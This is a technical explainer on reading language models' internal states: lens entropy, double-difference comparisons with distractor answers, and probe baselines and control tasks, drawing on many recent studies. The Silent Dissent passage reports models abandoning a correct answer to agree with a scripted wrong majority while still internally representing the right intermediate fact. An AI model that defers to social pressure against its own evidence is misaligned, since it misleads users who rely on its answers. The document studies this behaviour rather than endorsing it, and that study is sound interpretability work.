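Entropy depends on the size of the differences between logits as well as their order, so a lens that gets the scale wrong gives the wrong entropy. If a lens halved all the logit differences in the reading where Italy has 90% of the country probability, Italy would still come first, but its share would fall to 32% and the within-category entropy would rise from 1.0 bit to 4.5. A lens that exaggerated the differences would make an undecided layer look settled. This kind of rescaling doesn't change ranks, which is an advantage of measuring the order of the options, as Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal did.

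In early layers, the order may be unreliable too, as Gupta and colleagues found with the logit lens. The low entropy at the start of Llama models may therefore be an artifact of the lens, which gives most of the probability to a few tokens. The tuned lens corrects the scale, but its training can add a default of its own, as described earlier.

### Answers that share a first token

Entropy can also be too low when an answer has several tokens. If a tokenizer splits "United States", "United Kingdom" and "United Arab Emirates" after the first word, a readout can put all its probability on "United" and have an entropy of zero. If the three countries are equally likely, the uncertainty about the country is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. *How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (2025) avoids the problem by measuring entropy only on tasks with one-token answers, such as "yes" and "no". It describes collecting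 every possible answer and its probability as infeasible for longer answers and open-ended questions.

A list of countries is short enough to score each full name at the model's output:

p(United Kingdom) = p(United) × p(Kingdom given United)

This doesn't apply directly to an intermediate layer. The second factor comes from the vector at "United", which the model computes only once that word is in its input. The vector at "of" in the Colosseum prompt gives a distribution over first tokens only, so its entropy can't show whether the answer is already settled between two countries whose names start with the same token.

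## Comparison with wrong answers of the same category

Comparing scores can separate a retrieved answer from a default, which entropy cannot do. A researcher can compare the score of "Italy" with that of a wrong answer of the same category, such as "Spain", to remove the effect of the category. Comparing the score of "Italy" for one landmark with its score for another removes the effect of a default. Isolating what the landmark contributes requires both comparisons.

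### What each comparison cancels

The earlier formula, z_c(x) = a(x) + b_c + s_c(x), splits country c's logit for landmark x into a term a(x) shared by all countries, an advantage b_c that country c has for every landmark, and a term s_c(x) that depends on both the country and the landmark. Let x be the Colosseum and x′ the Alhambra, a palace in Spain.

The first comparison keeps the landmark and changes the country:

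z_Italy(x) − z_Spain(x) = (b_Italy − b_Spain) + [s_Italy(x) − s_Spain(x)]

The shared term a(x) cancels out. Spain is a *same-category distractor* here. The comparison still includes any default preference between the two countries, because Italy may score higher than Spain for every landmark.

The second keeps the country and changes the landmark:

z_Italy(x) − z_Italy(x′) = [a(x) − a(x′)] + [s_Italy(x) − s_Italy(x′)]

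Comparing Italy's logit between the two prompts cancels the model's default preference for Italy, but the expected category affects the result again. If the model expects a country more strongly in one prompt than in the other, the logits for both Italy and Spain will be higher in that prompt.

The *double difference* takes Italy's lead over Spain for the Colosseum and subtracts its lead for the Alhambra:

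D = [z_Italy(x) − z_Spain(x)] − [z_Italy(x′) − z_Spain(x′)]

Both a and b cancel, which leaves only the s terms. The table works through three made-up cases.

| Case | Colosseum: Italy, Spain | Alhambra: Italy, Spain | Italy's lead at the Colosseum | Italy's rise between landmarks | Double difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default member | 6, 5 | 6, 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Default, with the category stronger in one prompt | 9, 8 | 5, 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
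| Answer depends on the landmark | 11, 6 | 7, 10 | 5 | 4 | 8 |

Italy rises by 4 in both of the last two rows, but the rise reflects something about the Colosseum only in the last row. In that row, Italy leads Spain by 5 for the Colosseum and trails it by 3 for the Alhambra, so D is 5 − (−3) = 8. The odds of Italy over Spain are therefore about 3,000 (e⁸) times as high for the Colosseum as for the Alhambra. Log-probabilities give the same D as logits because, within a prompt, the softmax divides both countries' exponentiated logits by the same total.

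D can be positive even when the wrong answer scores higher in one of the prompts. If Italy led 11 to 6 for the Colosseum and 9 to 8 for the Alhambra, D would be 4, yet Italy would score higher both times. The landmark affects the scores, but not enough to overcome the default. The two leads are therefore worth reporting along with D.

*PACT* (Lin, 2026) uses the double difference to train a model to choose among listed answers. The two texts in each training pair differ by a few words in one sentence, and this difference changes the right answer. In one pair, a customer requests a correction either 6 or 9 days after a renewal, and the policy allows a credit only within 7 days. Lin proves that adding the same preferences to both texts leaves D unchanged, even if those preferences favour one answer. The training also uses a third version without the deciding sentence. Neither answer should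 lead in that version, so any lead is a default.

One assumption behind the cancellation is that the logits in both prompts are on the same scale. Suppose Italy's only advantage is a default lead of 3 over Spain, but the normalization doubles all logit differences in the Colosseum prompt. Italy then leads by 6 for the Colosseum and 3 for the Alhambra, so D is 3 even though the model has used no information about either landmark. The signs of the two leads are safer evidence, because rescaling cannot turn a lead into a deficit. If Italy leads for the Colosseum and Spain leads for the Alhambra, a fixed preference for one country cannot explain both results.

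The other assumption, additivity, is that the default adds the same amount for every landmark. A model might instead default to Italy only when it doesn't recognise a name. Italy could then lead by 5 for the Colosseum because of retrieval and by 5 for an obscure ruin because of the default, so D would be 0 even though the model had retrieved the answer for the Colosseum.

### Changing the subject

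*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026), which studies adapters that feed images into language models, uses a version of the double difference based on counts instead of logits. To test whether a lens reveals what an image patch shows, the paper takes the share of dog patches on which "dog" outscores "cat" and subtracts the same share for cat patches. Under the logit lens, "dog" outscored "cat" even on cat patches until about layer 45. With dog pictures alone, this default would have looked like recognition. The J-lens separated the two animals from the first layer. This advantage did not carry over to three Qwen models, where the J-lens did poorly and the logit lens worked better, though only in late layers.

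Another way to measure a default is to use made-up subjects. Italy's lead over Spain for an invented landmark estimates b_Italy − b_Spain. A single name is not enough, because a name like "Castello Vermona" sounds Italian and would favour Italy. Averaging over names that suggest different languages reduces this problem.

Tuomi (2026), in *Contrastive Projection*, compared real and invented subjects by taking the vectors at the same layer and position in two matched prompts, subtracting one from the other and unembedding the result. One prompt for Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) began "Nikola Tesla, born in 1856, invented the". The other replaced Tesla with "Ludvig von Vogelkirche", born in 1859. The model continued both confidently, crediting the invented man with the first practical electric motor. At layer 28, the difference favoured "alternating" and "electric" on Tesla's side, but only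 pieces of the invented name, such as "Vog" and "von", on the other. An invented name with the same number of tokens as Tesla's gave much the same result.

In another pair, entropy did not distinguish the real subject from the invented one. Asked for the height of Mount Cook in New Zealand, Phi-2 gave the real mountain's 3,724 metres, and for an invented Mount Silverhorn in the same range it gave about 2,800. The entropy just before the answer was 2.14 for Cook and 2.36 for Silverhorn. The subtraction produced "volcano" and "climbers" for Cook, and plain numbers such as "1100" and "1200" for Silverhorn. The words for Cook suggest that the model had information about the mountain, but they do not include its height, so they are better evidence that the model recognised the subject than that it had resolved the answer by that layer. Tuomi also chose the published examples from several hundred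 readings.

Changing the relation instead of the subject reveals the category. When Tuomi subtracted "The currency of Japan is" from "The capital of Japan is", the top words were "Tokyo", "London", "Paris" and "Beijing". The reverse subtraction gave "yen", "dollar" and "yuan". Both prompts mention Japan, so the subtraction removes much of what would single out Tokyo or the yen.

The prompts need to match closely except in what the researcher means to vary. In a comparison of "The hot dog was" with "The cold dog was", changing "The" to "the" in the second prompt lowered the best food word at layer 20 from rank 3 to rank 12. Tuomi recommends prompts of equal length that share their first few words and end in the same token. The Colosseum prompt ends in "of" for any landmark, but its length can vary because some landmark names take more tokens than others.

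A measure may also separate invented names from real ones only because the invented names sound invented. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) pairs 50 questions about fake entities, such as the capital of "Norlandia", with 50 about real ones. A harder set adds obscure real places, such as Nauru, and real places with unusual names, such as Vanuatu. If a measure gives similar results for Vanuatu and Norlandia, it probably detects unfamiliarity rather than missing facts.

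A substitute chosen at random can change the kind of subject as well as its identity. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (2026) examines this in a model that answers queries using six items from a user's history. The model did better with the user's own history than with a random other user's, but the category labels of the six items, without their text, reproduced 86% of the difference. Most of the difference may therefore not reflect anything personal the model had learned. Another country's landmark is likewise a better substitute for the Colosseum than a river or a football club, because it keeps the category the same.

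### Answers that appear before the reasoning

Comparison with a distractor can also test whether a model already has an answer before it writes out its reasoning. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) gave Gemma-3-4B-it, a small Google model, 400 questions to answer step by step. They kept the 258 it answered correctly and applied the logit lens and the J-lens to every layer at every token before the reasoning began. They counted an answer as readable if it ranked first at any of these layers and tokens.

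Each question also had at least one distractor, such as "Lisbon" for "Madrid" or "hatchback" for "convertible". When a question had several, the researchers scored the one the lens ranked highest, which makes the control stricter.

| Type of question | Correct answers out of 100 | Right answer ranks first (logit lens, J-lens) | Strongest distractor ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval: science facts and capitals | 80 | 89%, 92% | at most 5% |
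| Multi-hop: a fact about the country where a celebrity was born | 44 | 39%, 43% | at most 5% |
| Serial: deductions, and keeping track of changes in a story | 73 | 53%, 63% | at most 5% |
| Ordering: arranging objects from clues | 61 | 7%, 5% | 16–20% |

One question was about the capital of the country that contains the Sydney Opera House. The J-lens ranked "Canberra" first at the question mark from layer 25 of 34, before the model had written "Australia". If the model had represented only the category "capital", other capitals should have ranked first about as often as the right ones. On the retrieval questions, the right answer ranked first at least 17 times as often as its strongest distractor.

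The distractor also corrects for the size of the search. A 30-token question in a 34-layer model has about 1,000 cells. If a word had a one-in-a-thousand chance of ranking first in each cell, independently of the others, it would rank first in at least one cell 63% of the time. Real cells are not independent, so this calculation cannot give the true chance rate. The distractor's 5% is a more realistic estimate because it comes from the same search as the answer's rate.

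Ordering puzzles are the negative case. The distractor's higher figure there need not mean that the model favoured a wrong answer, because each puzzle names several objects and only the strongest wrong one counts as the distractor. If a puzzle had four wrong objects, and each object, right or wrong, had a 6% chance of ranking first, at least one of the wrong ones would rank first about 22% of the time. This is close to the 16–20% that Zahedi and colleagues found, so their results fit a model that does not favour any of the objects until it starts reasoning.

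Comparing the right answer with a distractor cannot rule out that the model prefers one answer by default, and keeping only correctly answered questions makes this problem worse. A model that answers "True" to every true-or-false question would get right exactly those whose answer is "True". On these questions, the right answer would always rank first, although the model had worked out nothing. Some of the serial questions are deductions with truth values as answers, so a preference of this kind could contribute to their 53% and 63%. It is a less likely explanation for the retrieval questions, whose answers vary widely. Changing a premise so that the right answer becomes "False" would test for it.

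The early answer may also play no part in the reasoning that follows. Zahedi and colleagues edited the vectors in their experiment on the Dallas question, but not here.

### Choosing the distractor

A country that texts rarely mention is an easy wrong answer for the correct one to outscore. If the standing advantages of Italy and Nauru were 2 and −3, Italy would score 5 higher before the prompt named any landmark. Spain would be a better choice because its advantage is close to Italy's. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), which studies whether models give a capital they have memorised or a different one supplied in the prompt, scores both the country in the question and the distractor country by how common their names are in web pages, news and Wikipedia. These scores are only a rough guide to a country's standing advantage, because a common name need not be a common answer to the question.

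Another solution is to pair answers with distractors at random. If every country is the distractor about as often as it is the right answer, the standing advantages roughly cancel in the average, though not in any single case. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) used a control of this kind to study models that give in to a majority. They asked a model to complete statements such as "The capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located is". To complete this one, the model needs an intermediate answer, Spain, which they call the *bridge*. After the model had answered, three scripted participants all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the model had to complete the statement again.

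The researchers measured how often the bridge was among the 100 highest-ranked tokens at the start of the second answer, then subtracted the rate for a control bridge, taken at random from another fact of the same category and absent from the conversation. The table gives this difference, averaged over selected layers, for cases in which the model gave in.

| Model | Share of answers that gave in | J-lens, bridge minus control | Logit lens, bridge minus control | J-lens, with the first answer hidden |
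|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

In three of the models, the original bridge was therefore readable well above the control while the model was stating the majority's answer. The last column comes from a repeat in which the researchers replaced the model's own first answer with "(answer submitted)". The bridge remained readable, so the models must have been able to derive it from the question. Hiding the answer also changed how often the models switched to the majority's answer, from 8% to 89% for Qwen3.5-4B, so the cases in that column are not all the same as in the main experiment.

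Random pairing cancels a default less well when a few answers dominate. Ni and Zou never paired a bridge with itself, so a very common bridge appears less often as a control than as an answer. Suppose France were the bridge in half of all items, and a model always had France, and no other country, in its top 100. The original bridge would score 0.5. The control could be France only in the other half of the items, and it would be France in about half of those. It would therefore score about 0.25, leaving a difference of about 0.25 without any retrieval.

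Another of Ni and Zou's tests makes a pure default unlikely. The bridge scored between 0.48 and 0.79 when the models first answered alone. When a coordinator told them which answer to report, its score fell to 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and to between 0.00 and 0.04 in the other three. A preference that did not depend on the question should have remained, since the prompt still contained the same subject. The test also shows that a score near zero proves little, because a model that only has to repeat an answer may not compute the bridge at all. Llama's score rose from 0.03 to 0.25 once its first answer was hidden from it.

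The result also depends on the threshold of 100. With the top 10 tokens instead, the difference was 0.12 for Qwen3.5-4B and 0.00 for the other models. With the top 500, it ranged from 0.21 to 0.70. When ranks are compared without a threshold, the J-lens still placed the bridge above the control in all four models, but its advantage over the logit lens disappeared for Qwen3.6-27B and slightly reversed for Gemma. In those two models, the logit lens also ranked the bridge above the control, but mostly outside the top 100.

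A high percentile rank can be misleading. In an example from *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026), the right token ranked 1,155th in a vocabulary of 248,320, which is in the top 0.5%, but nothing near the top of the readout was related to its topic. Comparing its rank with those of other words of the same kind would show whether it is unusual.

### Changing the evidence

The double difference also works when the subject stays the same and the evidence about it changes. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, studied why models with access to web search give outdated answers. Part of their study concerns athletes who changed clubs after the models' training had ended. They compared two prompts about the same player, both of which stated the old club as a fact and asked for the current one. One prompt also included the player's current Wikipedia page, which names the new club.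 For each club, they measured how much adding the page changed its score:

Δ_new = score(new club, with page) − score(new club, without page)

Δ_old = score(old club, with page) − score(old club, without page)

Subtracting the second from the first gives a double difference, which cancels any general rise in the scores of club names and any fixed preference for either club. For example, Anthony Gordon moved from Newcastle United to Barcelona. At layer 35 of qwen3-8b, the page raised Barcelona's logit-lens score by 15.59 and lowered Newcastle's by 5.96, so the double difference was 21.55. The model answered "Barcelona" with the page and "Newcastle United" without it.

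Walters and colleagues averaged the two changes over the upper third of the layers. The last two columns show the difference between these averages, measured with the logit lens.

| Model | Cases in which the model gave the new club | Cases in which it gave the old club | Gain when the model gave the new club | Gain when it gave the old club |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-4-31b | 62 | 9 | 40.2 | 6.2 |
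| gpt-oss-20b | 23 | 34 | 4.7 | 1.7 |
| qwen3-8b | 40 | 13 | 16.9 | 5.8 |

The gain is positive even where the model still answered with the old club. The page raised the new club's score relative to the old club's, but not enough to overcome the old club's lead. In those cases, qwen3-8b and gpt-oss-20b typically ranked the new club above the old one for part of the upper layers, and the old club overtook it near the end. Predictions of the model's output based on the layers where the new club led would have been wrong.

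Walters and colleagues warn that the sizes are comparable only within a row, partly because the J-lens stretches some directions far more than others. For qwen3-8b, 48 of the lens's 4,096 directions account for 90% of its squared strength.

These gains show that the page affected the choice between the clubs, but the mere appearance of Barcelona's name in the text could have caused them. A page that mentioned Barcelona only as an opponent would be a useful control. If it produced the same gains, the model would be responding to the name rather than to the statement that Gordon plays for Barcelona.

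### How the list of candidates affects the result

Many studies score only a short list of answers and rescale their probabilities to add up to 1, which assumes that the answer belongs to the expected category. If "A" has 0.02% of the probability at some layer and "B" has 0.01%, rescaling gives "A" 67%, even though the model is very unlikely to answer with a letter at that layer.

Singh and colleagues asked models to judge whether news articles were real or fake, and counted a layer as correct only if the right letter was the top token in the whole vocabulary. By this measure, accuracy was close to zero until about layer 22 of 32. If only "A" and "B" had been candidates, a layer with no information about the answer would have scored about 50%.

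Scores that have not been rescaled have the opposite problem, since a rise in the whole category raises the score of every member. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) measures how strongly a trained model has acquired a preference, such as one for a particular animal. It takes probabilities over the full vocabulary and subtracts those of a control model with matched training. If training had made all animal words more likely in the first model but not in the control, every animal would show a gain. The paper then compares the animals with each other by ranking their gains.

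Adding the right answer to the list of candidates can change the result even more. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* introduces Concept Lens, a method for reading phrases that no single token covers, such as "black hole". The model proposes candidate phrases, and the method scores each against the vector. In the paper's main test, a reading succeeds if the right phrase ranks in the top ten, among the candidates and all single tokens, at any layer in a chosen band. Across five models and two versions of the method, readings succeeded for 23% to 62% of 2,400 prompts. When the researchers added the right phrase to the candidates, the success rate rose to between 80% and 99%.

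The lower figure measures how often the method finds a concept without help, and the higher figure measures how well it ranks a concept that someone has already named. A random ordering would succeed at most 0.33% of the time, but this is a weak baseline because almost any word related to the prompt would beat it. A high rank is much stronger evidence when the list also contains wrong answers of the same category.

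A more demanding test in the paper uses pairs of prompts that ask for the same property of two different concepts, and keeps only the pairs for which the model had proposed both concepts unaided. In 85.5% to 98.5% of these pairs, depending on the model, each prompt's vector favoured its own concept over the other. A fixed preference for one concept would fail for one of the two prompts. But only 98 to 204 of the 1,200 pairs qualified, and these may be the ones whose concepts are easiest to read. If the two concepts are different kinds of thing, the vector may only need to encode the right kind to pass.

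A list can also omit the form in which the model would write the answer. Walters and colleagues represented each club by the first tokens of the distinctive words in its name and used the highest-scoring token. The model began roughly a third to a half of its replies with something else, such as a formatting mark or "FC". Taking the best of several tokens also favors clubs with longer names.

The position of the reading also matters. *The Elephant in the Question* (2026) looks for the name of an object in models that produce both text and images. At a layer fixed in advance, the name was rarely among the ten most likely tokens. At the best later token, which was usually part of the chat format, the logit lens and the J-lens found the name for most questions in one of the models. A fixed position can miss an answer that the model represents elsewhere, but searching across positions gives every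 candidate more chances to appear. Running the same search for a distractor, as Zahedi and colleagues did, can show how much of the improvement comes from those extra chances.

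## Evidence from trained probes

The comparisons so far use the scores of words in the model's vocabulary. A probe can detect information that no lens translates into words, but it can learn to use anything that predicts the label. If the relation or the spelling of a name predicts "Italy", a probe can score well on vectors that contain no retrieved fact.

### Scoring well without a retrieved fact

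Suppose a researcher trains a probe to predict one of 40 countries from layer-20 vectors. The prompts are split equally between questions about the country of a landmark, a car maker and a dish. The researcher also trains baselines without the model's vectors. One baseline is given only the relation and learns to answer "Japan" for every car maker, which is right 30% of the time, and "Italy" for every landmark and dish, which is right 15% of the time. Another is given only the spelling of the subject's name and learns patterns such as "Castello" and "Schloss". The figures in the table are made up.

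| What the classifier sees | Accuracy on new subjects |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random guess) | 2.5% |
| Relation only | 20% |
| Spelling of the name only | 45% |
| Relation and spelling | 50% |
| Layer-20 vector | 60% |

The probe is right 24 times as often as a random guess, but only 10 percentage points more often than a baseline classifier given the relation and the spelling of the subject's name. This gain may not come from retrieved facts, because the model's vectors may encode the language of a name better than a small baseline can learn it. A probe that only matched the baseline might also still be using retrieved facts, for subjects whose spelling also predicts the answer.

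*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) includes a task in which the label depended on whether an identifier existed in a fixed knowledge base. For a Qwen model, the identifier alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.98. A probe on the hidden states also predicted errors well, but adding it to a baseline built from the model's output raised the AUROC by only 0.002 for Qwen and 0.004 for Llama. On multiple-choice questions, the gains were 0.03 and 0.06.

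### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a way to estimate how much of a score comes from the probe's own learning. They trained probes to assign parts of speech, using 45 tags and vectors from ELMo, a language model that predates most of those discussed here. For the *control task*, they gave each distinct word a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. "Ran" might always count as a preposition, for example. Since grammar does not predict these tags, a probe has to memorise them word by word. They then defined

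selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, giving it a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. Although the two probes did about equally well on the real task, the second probe's score is much weaker evidence about the vectors because that probe is so able to memorise.

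Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the identity of each word is easier to read in the first layer. Similarly, a probe for a landmark's country might do best at an early layer because the landmark's name is easy to read there and the probe has learned which country goes with which name.

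*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether a control score measures only the probe. Its method scored 74% on a control task. That score would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Control-task labels are random, but the vectors still encode each word's identity, so a high score partly reflects the information in the vectors.

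### Controls for a particular answer

Training a probe on random labels for each landmark would measure how well it memorises landmarks. Testing the probe only on landmarks that were not in its training data is a simpler way to rule out memorisation. It also makes the original control task useless, because no probe can beat chance on random labels for names it has never seen. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues left out control tasks for this reason when they trained probes to count letters in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026).

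Testing on new landmarks does not rule out the other shortcuts. A probe that has learned to associate "Castello" with Italy will apply the pattern to castles it has not seen, and a probe that has learned the most common answer will still predict it. A researcher can measure these shortcuts by shuffling the real labels within a group that shares the shortcut.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this kind of control for probes that predict whether copying a vector from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying succeeds more often with vectors from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well by detecting only a vector's position. The paper therefore trains control probes on labels shuffled among vectors from the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but breaks the link between labels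 and individual vectors. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in a Llama model and 0.26 in a Qwen model.

For the Colosseum prompt, the relation would replace the position. Shuffling the countries among all landmarks keeps Italy at 15% of the answers, so a control probe can learn that Italy is common but not which landmarks are in Italy. A stricter version shuffles labels only among landmarks with similar-sounding names. The control probe can then still learn that most landmarks with "Castello" in their names are in Italy, and the real probe has to outperform it.

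*Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) keeps the real labels and replaces the vectors with random ones. A probe trained on random vectors can only learn how common each label is, so subtracting its score from the real probe's score removes the advantage of guessing common answers. The subtraction doesn't remove any advantage the real probe gets from information in the vectors about the relation or the name's spelling.

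Sorting a probe's errors shows which level it has learned. Suppose a probe chooses among 120 labels: 40 countries, 40 languages and 40 currencies. It is right 19% of the time, compared with 0.8% for random guessing. If 95% of its predictions are in the right category, then

accuracy = 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19

When the probe gets the category right, it also gets the answer right 20% of the time. If the most common member of each category is the answer equally often, the probe may have learned only the category and its most common member. Errors within the category help check this. A probe that outputs "Italy" for most foreign landmarks has learned a default answer, while one that confuses Italy mainly with Spain and Portugal may be relying on how names sound.

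A probe can pass all these tests by reading a fact that the prompt did not ask for. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) show how this could happen in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*. They proved that a one-layer transformer can store a subject's attributes for every relation in the subject's own vector, and that the MLP can then select the one the prompt asks for. Small models they trained on artificial facts learned roughly this structure. When they froze the MLP and gave the model suitable subject vectors for an entirely new set of facts, it answered correctly without retraining.

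If a real model stores facts this way, a probe could read "Italy" from the vector at "Colosseum" even when the prompt asks when the Colosseum was built and "Italy" is not the answer. Running the country probe on prompts that ask about a different relation would test for this. If the probe works just as well there, it reads what the model associates with the landmark, whether or not the model has selected it as the answer.

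### Subtracting what the members share

Let v_c be the average vector for prompts whose correct answer is country c. Split it into a part g that is the same for every country and a part u_c that is specific to that country:

v_c = g + u_c

The average over all the countries is v̄ = g + ū, where ū is the average of the specific parts. Subtracting it from Italy's vector gives

v_Italy − v̄ = (g + u_Italy) − (g + ū) = u_Italy − ū

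The part shared by all prompts cancels, including the expected category and any default that is equally strong in every prompt. Each country counts once in v̄, so a common answer doesn't dominate the average. The features that make a name sound Italian remain, because they differ between countries. Some of the category also remains if a prompt represents it more strongly than average.

The subtraction makes no difference to an ordinary linear probe that chooses among countries. Its scores are W h + b, and

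W(h − v̄) + b = W h + (b − W v̄)

The probe can make the same decisions whether or not a researcher subtracts the average from the vectors, because it can adjust its offset. Subtracting the average matters when the researcher unembeds the vectors, compares them by similarity or uses them to build a direction.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, found a large effect in the last of these cases. To find a direction that scores candidate answers to multiple-choice science questions, they took vectors from 50 questions with the right answer attached. From each vector, they subtracted either the vector for the question with no answer or the average vector for the same question with wrong answers. Guessing would be right about 25% of the time.

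| Model | Model's own probabilities | Right answer minus no answer | Right answer minus wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35.0% | 26.1% | 44.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 41.0% | 35.1% | 61.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 44.4% | 27.6% | 66.5% |

Subtracting the no-answer vector mostly isolated the change that occurs when any answer follows a question, which Armstrong and colleagues call "answer-ness". This change was much more consistent across questions than the difference between right and wrong answers, but it did little to help tell right answers from wrong ones. A clear, consistent difference between two sets of vectors can therefore be a difference in category. At one deeper layer of the Llama model, however, the answer-ness direction almost coincided with the direction separating right from wrong answers.

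### When the category is in the prompt

*Density Field State Space Models*, the June 2026 study of a compressed Mamba-2 model, used a classifier that assigned each prompt to the category with the nearest average vector. The classifier was right for 84% of prompts at layer 1 and 94% at layer 3, although the correct capital never ranked first at layer 3, as described earlier. The 445 prompts came from 19 categories, and always choosing the largest, which had 50 prompts, would be right 11% of the time.

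The classifier could succeed without the model retrieving an answer, because a prompt that begins "The capital of" already identifies the answer's category. The paper attributes the early separation to this kind of wording. The continent and currency categories each used a single prompt template and were clearly separate at layer 2, whereas the physics and medicine prompts varied in wording and never formed clear clusters. A classifier given only the prompt's words would probably do about as well on the single-template categories.

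The study also subtracted the average vector of all the prompts from each category's average and unembedded the result. At layer 33, this gave "located" and "situated" for capitals, and "blue", "color" and "green" for colours. The subtraction removes what all the questions share but keeps what distinguishes each category. Looking for a particular capital would have required subtracting the average of the capital prompts instead.

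Its evidence about particular capitals comes from exchanging the last token's vector between prompts about two countries. At layers 32 to 36, this reversed which of the two capitals was more probable for all 45 pairs. The category was thus easy to classify about thirty layers before the exchange had this effect. However, both capitals had very low probabilities, and the result comes from one model with 1.3 billion parameters.

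Researchers can test whether a category probe relies on more than wording by using prompts whose wording suggests the wrong category. *Structured but Silent* (2026) did this with probes that classify what a query requires of a model, such as transforming information or acting on the outside world. On 220 misleading queries, probes on Llama 3.1 8B beat a classifier based on word counts by 12 to 23 percentage points, depending on the type of requirement. The vectors the probes read therefore encoded information about the category that was not available from individual words.

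A probe for the category can also succeed because the vector encodes the answer. If a vector encodes "French", a probe can use that to classify the question as one about a language. Popovič and Färber found that their probes for relations were less precise when the relation had many possible answers. This is consistent with the probes relying partly on the answers, though relations with many answers may be harder to classify for other reasons.

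### Information that the output does not show

A probe's result and the model's output can differ because they depend on different directions in the same vector. The choice between "are" and "is", for example, depends only on the direction w_are − w_is. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies this difference during training. It calls information *available* if a linear probe can decode it from the final vector, and *natively expressed* if the model's unembedding gives the right word a higher score than the wrong one.

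They also decoded a vector from one point in training with the unembedding from another, which they call a *readout swap*:

margin = h_t · (w_are,s − w_is,s)

Here t is the training step of the vector and s is the training step of the unembedding. After "The keys to the cabinet", Pythia-1B at step 1,000 scored "is" higher than "are". When the researchers applied the unembedding from the end of training to the same vector, "are" scored higher.

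In Pythia-6.9B, a probe could classify the subject as singular or plural almost perfectly by training step 512. The model's verb predictions were still at chance, as were those made with the best unembedding from any other intermediate step. Probes given only the prompt's tokens, or random vectors, also stayed near chance. The information had reached the position where the model predicts the verb, but in a form that none of these unembeddings could use. The correct verb depends on this information, but the model may not yet have used it to predict one.

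Early in training, a logit lens can miss an expected category simply because the words in it have too little in common in the unembedding. In Pythia-160M, probes could not at first distinguish word categories using the words' unembedding vectors, but all 35 categories that He and colleagues tested were decodable by step 1,000. The gap between probe results and model output is largest early in training. In small models trained from scratch, raising the unembedding's learning rate closed the gap sooner and hardly changed the final loss.

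Datta and colleagues asked fully trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models how often a letter appears in a word, with equal numbers of questions whose answer was 1, 2 or 3. The models' accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. But in most layers, linear probes at the word's last token recovered the count more than 80% of the time on words they had not been trained on, whether or not the model then answered correctly. Probe accuracy was lower at the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer.

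This shows that the vectors contain spelling information, but it is weaker evidence that the model had counted the letters. The researchers trained a separate probe for each letter, and each might work equally well when the prompt asks about a different letter. In that case, the vector would contain the word's spelling in general, much as a landmark's vector may contain its country. Longer words also tend to contain more of any given letter, so a baseline that uses only word length would be useful.

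Datta and colleagues argue that the last layers suppress the correct count. They used the logit lens to track the gap in probability between the model's wrong answer and the right one, which grew most near the end. Qwen2.5-3B nearly always answered "1", and its last layer raised the probability of "1" by about 30%. But the gap also grows if a layer promotes "1" without changing the right count's score. The average covered only questions that the model got wrong, so the wrong answer had to be ahead by the end. The Qwen result therefore fits late promotion of a default number at least as well as it fits suppression of a correct count that the model had already worked out.

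### Familiar subjects

Several probes test whether a model recognises the subject of a question. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) found features in Gemma 2's middle layers that respond to known names, and others that respond to unknown names, across different kinds of entity. The features for unknown names were more active on titles of songs released after the model's training data ended. Such a feature shows neither the expected category nor the retrieved answer, since it would be equally active for the Colosseum and the Eiffel Tower.

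Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, compared familiarity with knowledge by giving four Polish models questions about famous, obscure and invented athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Linear probes distinguished the famous names from the invented ones with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. Yet when the models had to describe each of the 42 famous athletes in a sentence, the largest model was correct in all five attempts for only 19 athletes, and the smallest for none. More lenient marking raised these figures to 33 and 6.

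Some of the study's controls would also suit a probe for countries. Token count separated famous athletes' names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.68, because the invented names were slightly longer. Choosing the best of many layers can produce an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.74 even with shuffled labels, so the probes had to beat that range, not just 0.5. Probes trained on people did worse on cities until Brzezinka used the same question for both, so the drop came from the wording.

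In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), Brzezinka added a familiarity direction to the internal vectors of Gemma-4-12B. Depending on the direction's sign and strength, this raised the model's refusal rate on well-known names from 24% to 100% or lowered it on unknown names from 73% to zero. The direction affects whether the model answers, which is distinct from what the model has retrieved.

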